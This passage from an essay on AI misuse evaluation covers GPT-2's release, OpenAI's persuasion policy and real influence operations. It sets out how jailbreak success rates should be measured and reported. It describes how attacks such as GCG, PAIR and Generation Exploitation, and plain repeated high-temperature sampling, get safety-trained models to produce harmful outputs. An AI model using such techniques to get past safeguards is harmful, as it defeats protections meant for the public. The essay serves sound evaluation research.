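Comparing a release with the alternatives is a sound method, but this comparison was weak because it used only mean scores for stories on one subject. The credibility scale also has no known relation to harm, so nobody could tell whether 0.19 points was enough to make a new kind of misuse profitable.

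The gain looked small partly because the baseline was the 774-million model, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. Compared with the 355-million model, the gain was 0.84. A developer that always uses its own last release as the baseline could approve ten gains of 0.19, almost two points in all, without any one of them looking dangerous.

OpenAI had other reasons for the release, including that its monitoring had found no strong evidence of misuse. However, the public had not yet had the full model to misuse. The lack of observed misuse is also reassuring only if the monitoring would have caught misuse, and it could easily miss state-backed groups. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

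Replication was a stronger reason for the release. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues report that students at the Technical University of Munich and at Brown University had done so independently, and that one group had published a similar model. Withholding OpenAI's version would have stopped only misusers who could not or would not use someone else's. OpenAI had helped create this situation by describing its method and releasing the smaller versions, but it could no longer reverse that. Replication made the release reasonable, which the credibility scores alone would not have done.

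### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

Leading developers now have frameworks that specify which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they must do if a model has them. The first version of OpenAI's framework included persuasion as one of four categories of risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Each category had a scale from low to critical.

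OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, dropped persuasion. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Testers can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- The harm is "net new", so people could not bring it about at the same scale or cost with earlier tools, such as those available in 2021.
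- The harm is immediate or beyond remedy.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not go through them one by one. It also wrote that many of the problems need society-level solutions. Propaganda probably fits the last two criteria least well. Governments ran large campaigns before 2021, and the effects on attitudes that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded within months. But a bank run or an election can be over before the effects fade.

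Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called OpenAI's argument for the change "entirely unpersuasive". Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. The framework still gives fine-tuning as an example of suitable testing when OpenAI plans to release the weights.

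As a result, this framework would not require OpenAI to hold back a model, however high its success rate for false articles. The company relies instead on banning the use of its products for political campaigning, investigating misuse, and its Model Spec, the public guidelines for how its models should behave. OpenAI revised the guidelines in October 2026 and, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect them.

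Other developers have made different choices. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. Anthropic recognized the risk from highly persuasive models in its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy but set no threshold, because it considered the capability not yet well enough understood.

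The 2025 framework handles marginal risk better than the 2019 decision did. Its baseline is fixed at 2021, so small increases in risk across successive OpenAI releases still add up. However, if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor.

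These rules may change soon. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. In September, OpenAI still used the existing framework to classify a new model as critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*.

### Is text quality or distribution the bottleneck?

OpenAI's reports on the influence operations it finds among its users are some of the best public evidence on the steps that trials can't measure. One of these reports, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), describes a Russian operation and an Iranian one.

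The Russian operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America. Its local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. Much of what it published appeared to be their own research, not AI-generated text, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators seemed to use ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and that AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work.

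The operators claimed their widest reach from posing as a regional education authority in Peru, which needed few words. They got some schools to organize activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Polish news report about one event led a Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of impact, the highest rating it had given.

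The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and write emails pitching them to editors. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that about a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of these articles under the names of seven invented journalists. The operators also generated batches of political comments. OpenAI found little evidence that these comments attracted much engagement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

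The comments were easy to produce but few people responded to them, which supports the view that distribution is the bottleneck. OpenAI also found that false stories placed in established outlets seemed to reach more people than those spread through fake accounts. Musser notes that maintaining a network of accounts often costs more than writing the posts. If text makes up 20% of an operation's budget, a model that cuts the cost of text by two thirds saves only 13% of the total.

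However, better text can help an operation get distribution. The Iranian operators wrote for editors, who are unlikely to accept an article that reads badly. Musser's model leaves out gains in quality, but he points out that copied posts and awkward foreign phrasing have often helped investigators expose operations. Fluent and varied text removes those clues, so an operation's accounts may last longer.

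The evidence suggests that distribution is the bottleneck for bulk comments. Quality and distribution are harder to separate for articles in real outlets, and we can't tell from the reports how many articles the same people would have placed without ChatGPT. OpenAI compared the fake think tank to a 2020 Russian operation that posed as an independent news outlet before ChatGPT existed. Its reports also cover only the operations it catches on its own services, so they leave out anyone running a model with public weights.

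The operators' own accounts of their impact are unreliable. According to CNA, the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had no part in them. Business Today says the Iranian operation's internal reports appeared to inflate its results.

Developers could measure part of the missing comparison by running misuse trials with consenting editors as judges. Each editor would receive pitches from people working with the model and from people working alone, without knowing which were which. If editors accepted 12% of the assisted pitches and 10% of the unassisted ones, the model would mainly help an operator send more pitches. If they accepted 30% and 10%, text quality would be a bottleneck, and a higher success rate would increase an operation's reach as well as lower its costs.

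## What to report so that topics can be compared

Suppose a developer tests two topics before a release. On topic A, 10% of outputs are convincing harmful texts, and the testers make one try per request. On topic B, only 3% are convincing, but the testers make ten tries per request and count the request as a success if any of them works. They will report about 10% for A and 26% for B. A reader who sees only those percentages will think B is riskier, although a single try on A is more than three times as likely to succeed. With ten tries on both topics, the rates would be 65% for A and 26% for B.

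### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions for a valid comparison. Both rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

They explain the first condition with a medical trial. Nobody would accept a trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, however many patients took part. The comparison of A and B has the same flaw, and testing a million requests on each topic would make the ranking more precise without correcting it.

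Chouldechova and colleagues define what a success rate estimates by specifying the rule for success, the population of requests the test is meant to represent, and the attacker's resources and constraints. The definition also needs a rule for combining several tries into one result. When testers compare topics, the requests have to differ, but the other parts of the definition should stay the same.

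Published research often breaks the first condition. In one paper that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a jailbreak called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG, the optimized suffix. The GCG figure came from one output per request. For Generation Exploitation, the researchers drew eight outputs under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, 392 in all, and a scoring model picked one for the judge to grade. If each output had a 1% chance of success, 392 independent outputs would include at least one success 98% of the time. So we can't tell from these two percentages which attack is better.

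Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of that experiment with 49 outputs per request at every setting. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance to a small one, which is enough to produce a success when a user gets 49 tries.

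In another test, they sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but much of a jailbreak's apparent strength may come from the number of tries.

Those 160 requests also illustrate the second condition. A topic can look dangerous simply because the testers' requests were harmless. One of the requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests in the category for political activities, one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy prohibited, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The earlier study had nevertheless treated a success rate above 80% in this category as evidence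 that OpenAI's models broke the policy.

A judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both sides. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each succeed 50% of the time and the judge correctly labels 80% of each model's outputs, but the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. It follows that the judge passes 90% of the first model's successes and 30% of its failures, but 76% and 16% of the second's. The first rate is too high because most of the judge's errors on that model are failures it passes, and the second is too low because most are successes it misses.

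The same can happen with topics. Suppose a model succeeds 20% of the time on both a famous singer and a small-town bank, and the judge passes 90% of the successes on each. Suppose the judge also wrongly passes 5% of the failures about the singer and 40% of those about the bank, because it can't check the bank's details. The reported success rates will then be 22% for the singer and 50% for the bank. To detect this, testers need human labels for each topic, or at least for well-covered and poorly covered topics separately.

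### The reporting list

As Kaur observes, a harm rate depends on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling protocol as well as the model, so readers need to know all of them to compare topics.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Topics, and how the testers chose them | Treating hand-picked topics as typical |
| Topic coverage, and how the testers measured it | Applying a rate from famous subjects to obscure ones |
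| Success criterion, and the judge's error rates by topic | Mistaking a lenient judge for a dangerous topic |
| Prompts per topic, and how the testers wrote them | Treating one lucky wording as typical of a topic |
| Outputs and successes for each topic | Hiding easy and hard topics in a pooled rate |
| Retry count, stopping rule and aggregation rule | Comparing one try with ten |
| Share of outputs kept, and who chose them | Crediting the model with the selector's work |
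| Decoding settings | Blaming the topic for an effect of the temperature |
| Model version and active safeguards | Applying the result to a model nobody tested |
| Fine-tuning data and computation | Mistaking weak elicitation for a lack of ability |
| Hours and cost for each topic | Comparing a month's work with an afternoon's |
| Confidence intervals, and how the testers computed them | Ranking topics by luck |
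| Discarded runs, with reasons | Missing results that would have changed the rate |

The number of prompts matters because the best score among many wordings is usually partly due to luck. Suppose every wording truly succeeds 10% of the time, and the testers draw 20 outputs from each. If they try two wordings for the singer and 40 for the bank, the best wording will appear to succeed about 14% of the time for the singer and 27% for the bank, although the topics are equally risky.

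The aggregation rule is worth stating in a full sentence because researchers use "attack success rate" for results that count several tries in different ways. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the literature and found that many definitions were ambiguous and that the code published with the papers often left out the calculation.

Developers should report results both with and without safeguards. Reporting only results with safeguards active may make the model look safer than it will be once someone finds a way around them. But removing safeguards doesn't always raise scores. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point to two chemical and biological tests in which an OpenAI model did better with its safety measures than without them. They suggest that the retraining that removes refusals may damage other abilities.

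Discarding runs can raise or lower the reported success rate. When Menon and Cheng tested the persuasive rewording attack, they left out requests for which the rewording step kept returning nothing. Their rates of 16.16% for Vicuna and 60.82% for Zephyr are consistent with 16 successes in 99 requests and 59 in 97. Counting the excluded requests as failures would give 16% and 59%, so the exclusions change the rates little, and readers can check this because Menon and Cheng disclosed them. But a tester with five successes in 100 outputs who discards 50 failures as malformed would report 10% instead of 5%.

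Testers need to state whether their intervals account for the clustering of results within topics and prompts. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for NIST, recommend explicit statistical models partly because these also estimate the difficulty of each test item and the sources of variation in the results.

A developer can supply most of the list from one log with a row for every output, including those it later discards. Each row would record the topic, prompt, model version, settings, time and verdict. Anyone with the log can calculate the mean rate, the any-of-ten rate or the all-of-ten rate, and can apply a new judge to the old outputs if the developer saved them. Chouldechova and colleagues say the problems they describe are often impossible to correct afterwards without such detailed records. They had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing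 data weren't enough.

### Success curves at matched effort

An any-of-ten rate, even when carefully reported, describes the risk only from a user who makes ten tries. A success curve gives the chance of at least one success for each number of tries k, from one up to some limit, so readers can look up the risk for the number of tries they are worried about.

A single point on the curve can rank topics incorrectly. Suppose two topics each include ten specific requests. On the first topic, the model always succeeds on two requests and never on the other eight. On the second, each try at any request has a 5% chance of success.

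| Tries per request | First topic | Second topic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 23% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 100 | 20% | 99% |

The first topic is riskier if a provider cuts users off after four tries, and the second is far riskier if the developer publishes the weights.

A report should include both the curve and the counts behind it. For the table below, testers drew 200 outputs for one request on each of the topics introduced at the start of this section, A and B.

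| Topic | Successes in 200 outputs | One try (95% interval) | Ten tries (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 10% (6% to 15%) | 66% (47% to 80%) |
| B | 6 | 3% (1% to 6%) | 27% (11% to 49%) |

The intervals for ten tries overlap slightly, but this is not good evidence that the topics are equal. If they were, a gap as large as 20 successes against 6 would occur in fewer than 1 in 100 such tests.

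Both curves should also come from the same elicitation effort. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers match the number of responses and report how safeguard failures accumulate over repeated requests. They add that equal numbers of responses don't guarantee equal computation, since one attack may use extra models or produce longer texts. For topics, matched effort would mean the same number of wordings, the same hours of prompt writing and the same time to search for background documents. The testers may still find more for the singer than for the bank, and that difference is part of the result because a misuser would encounter it too.

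Testers can draw one curve for plain requests and others for higher levels of effort, as long as each comparison changes only one thing. McCaslin and colleagues include an example table comparing levels of effort, with invented results. In it, a model scores 47.3% with standard prompting, 52.6% with better supporting software, and 63.7% with that software, more computing resources and the best of five outputs. They give the last result as 16.4 points above the baseline. But the baseline is the average of five runs, so some of the gain comes from keeping the best output. Readers can see this because every row includes the sampling method.

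### OpenAI's 50% against the list

OpenAI wrote in 2019 that GPT-2 could produce reasonable samples about half the time on well-covered topics but could perform poorly on technical ones. This statement compares topics, so the list applies to it. The marks below follow McCaslin and colleagues' scoring for modern reports, with one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one.

| Item | What OpenAI's announcement gave | Points |
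|---|---|---|
| Topics and choice | Three examples and "and so on" | ½ |
| Coverage | "Highly represented in the data", with no count | ½ |
| Criterion and judge | The word "reasonable" | 0 |
| Prompts per topic | Nothing | 0 |
| Outputs and successes | "About 50%", with no counts | 0 |
| Retries, stopping, aggregation | "A few tries", and labels on eight samples | ½ |
| Selection | An admission that staff chose the eight samples by hand | ½ |
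| Decoding settings | Top-k truncation, with no value for k | ½ |
| Model and safeguards | The 1.5-billion-parameter model, with no refusal training described | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | No task-specific training | 1 |
| Hours and cost | Nothing | 0 |
| Intervals | Nothing | 0 |
| Discarded runs | Nothing | 0 |

The total is 4½ out of 13. A more generous marker would give the full point for decoding, because the accompanying paper states that k was 40. McCaslin and colleagues count only what appears in the report itself, so that readers don't have to gather evidence from several documents.

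It would be unfair to blame OpenAI for failing a standard that didn't exist yet, and the announcement didn't present the 50% as the result of a formal test. But the score does show that the number is of little use. Readers can't work out how much the rates for familiar and technical topics differed, because OpenAI gave no rate for the technical ones. The word "reasonable" may also have meant different things for the two groups, since a technical article with one wrong formula may be useless. And if the staff who read the technical samples weren't experts, they probably missed some errors, which would make the gap look smaller than it was.

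In May 2019, OpenAI published about 250,000 outputs from each model size with top-k truncation and about 250,000 without it. Researchers could apply their own success criterion to these texts, but they couldn't reconstruct the 50% figure.

A fuller statement need not have been much longer. With invented figures, it could have read, "We drew 40 outputs on each of 12 topics that appear in at least 1,000 training documents, using one prompt per topic and a top-k of 40. Two readers from outside the company judged that 247 of the 480 outputs made sense from beginning to end. Successes per topic ranged from 9 to 34 out of 40. We discarded no outputs."

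### What standards ask for now

STREAM, a voluntary standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, is the closest to this list. Researchers from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford wrote it after consulting 23 experts, including some from AI companies. Its 28 questions cover how a developer built and graded a test, elicited the model's abilities and interpreted the results.

STREAM covers many of the same items. It calls for the model version, the active safeguards, the prompts and sampling methods, the fine-tuning data, the limits on computing resources, the number of runs and some measure of uncertainty. If a program graded the answers, the developer must state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or another program. The invented example of a good answer on safeguards mentions 47 jailbreak techniques that an internal team developed over 240 person-hours, which is far more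 useful to a reader than a claim that testers tried hard.

None of STREAM's 28 questions is specifically about topic coverage, the number of successes on each topic or the number of discarded runs. This first version of STREAM is meant for question sets about chemical and biological weapons, where developers usually report one score for the whole set. STREAM says that it isn't sufficient for adversarial testing, but that many of its requirements should carry over. It assesses only the reporting, so a developer could answer every question well about a badly designed test.

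The list above omits some of STREAM's questions because they matter more for the release decision than for comparing topics. One is which results would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability, and whether the developer set those thresholds before running the test. Others are how well people do on the same test and how long reviewers had to interpret the results before deployment.

Government guidance has focused on more routine tests. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, published draft practices for automated benchmark tests (AI 800-2) and asked for comments by the end of March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as voluntary. They cover choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. The center expects to write further guidelines for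 other kinds of evaluation.

Guidance from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, does not cover the interpretation of results or adversarial testing of safeguards, including tests that can be automated, such as refusal tests. Many misuse trials would therefore fall outside its scope, although testers could still use its advice on elicitation.

An earlier NIST document, AI 800-1, deals directly with misuse. It gives developers draft guidelines for managing the risk that people will deliberately use their models to cause harm. According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the second draft was open for comment until March 2025. McCaslin and colleagues describe tests of dangerous capabilities as a key part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Like the other commitments they list, the Code concerns catastrophic risks more than false news articles.

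### What developers publish now

Researchers have begun to check developers' reports against a common standard, STREAM. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (Reed et al., 2025) applies it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed available. All three reports predate STREAM. A similar comparison for misleading text would be harder, because developers divide the subject into different categories and often test whether the model complies rather than whether readers believe the text.

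The October 2026 report on Beam shows both good and bad practice. According to its summary, Beam refuses or changes the subject on 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The second figure is useful because a model could reach 100% on the first by refusing everything. But Reflection averaged the 88.9% over both conversation turns and categories of harm, so readers can't tell how Beam does on any one turn or category. If there were ten categories, Beam could refuse 98% of requests in nine and only 7% in the tenth, and still average 88.9%. The average over turns could likewise hide a tendency to refuse at first and comply later.

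The results of the tests that Reflection commissioned from Gray Swan come closer to covering the list, since they separate influence operations from other harms and show success both per attempt and per scenario. If they also showed when an attack first succeeded in each scenario, a reader could compare the success curve for influence operations with the one for cyberattacks.

### Prompts that help misusers

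Publishing the most effective prompts would help people misuse the model, so a developer can instead publish the number of prompts, outputs and successes for each topic and keep the wording private. Readers could still calculate intervals and success curves, and they could see if testers had tried 40 wordings on one topic and two on another.

Counts can be sensitive as well. If a table shows success rising from 2% to 40% once the model has background documents, a misuser can learn from it what to try next. This reveals little in the case of false articles, because most people would think of it themselves. For weapons, the names of the most successful methods or subjects may be the dangerous part. In that case, the developer could replace topic names with codes and publish only the broad category and the level of coverage.

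Readers can't check details that are withheld from a report, so someone else has to. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. The statement would be more useful if it covered what the body received, whether it reran any trials, and how its counts compared with the developer's than if it only confirmed that the body had reviewed the tests. For example, the body might draw 100 new outputs on five topics it chose and publish the number of successes alongside the developer's interval.

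### The cost of full reporting

Most of the list takes little work to publish if the developer keeps a log from the start. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own questions and found that a few sentences were often enough. They also provide a three-page template, partly because safety teams tend to write these reports under commercial deadlines.

Measuring the judge's error rates takes many hours of labeling. If a person needs two minutes to read an output, labeling 200 outputs on each of 20 topics takes 133 hours, and twice that if two people read each one. A small developer could instead label outputs on four topics, two well covered and two obscure, in about 27 hours. If the judge's error rates are similar on all four, the developer has some evidence that they don't depend much on coverage. If they differ, the developer shouldn't publish a ranking of topics until it has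 labeled more.

A developer that can't report everything on the list should still publish the success criterion, the model version, the procedure, and the number of outputs, successes and tries for each topic. These take only a few lines, and nobody outside the developer can reconstruct them. Others can measure coverage later, at least roughly, from public collections of text.

### Effort has no single unit

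Testers can match the number of tries exactly, but other kinds of effort are harder to add up. Menon and Cheng count calls to the model, but they cite work by Ehghaghi and colleagues that plots risk against computation instead. The two measures can rank attacks differently. In Menon and Cheng's tests, GCG ran for 250 steps and PAIR for 20, but each PAIR step uses a second model to write the new prompt and a third to judge the reply.

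People's time has no single price, so converting all effort to money doesn't make topics comparable. For example, testers might reach the same success rate on a topic with either 40 hours of writing and $20 of computing, or one hour of writing and $300 of computing.

| Value of an hour | 40 hours and $20 | One hour and $300 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $100 | $302 |
| $30 | $1,220 | $330 |

The first method is cheaper for an operator who pays $2 an hour, and the second for one who pays $30. If a developer reported only a total cost, the wage it chose would determine which method looked easier. If it reports hours, computing cost and calls separately, readers can calculate the total using the wages of the attackers they have in mind.

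Developers can also fix a few effort levels in advance and test every topic at each one. The lowest might be one plain prompt and ten tries. The next might add a day of prompt writing and background documents, and the highest might add fine-tuning with a set amount of computing. The boundaries would be arbitrary, but if developers agreed on them, a reader could compare the singer with the bank, or one company's model with another's, at the same level. The levels would need regular revision, because a method that takes a specialist a month today may be free to download next year.
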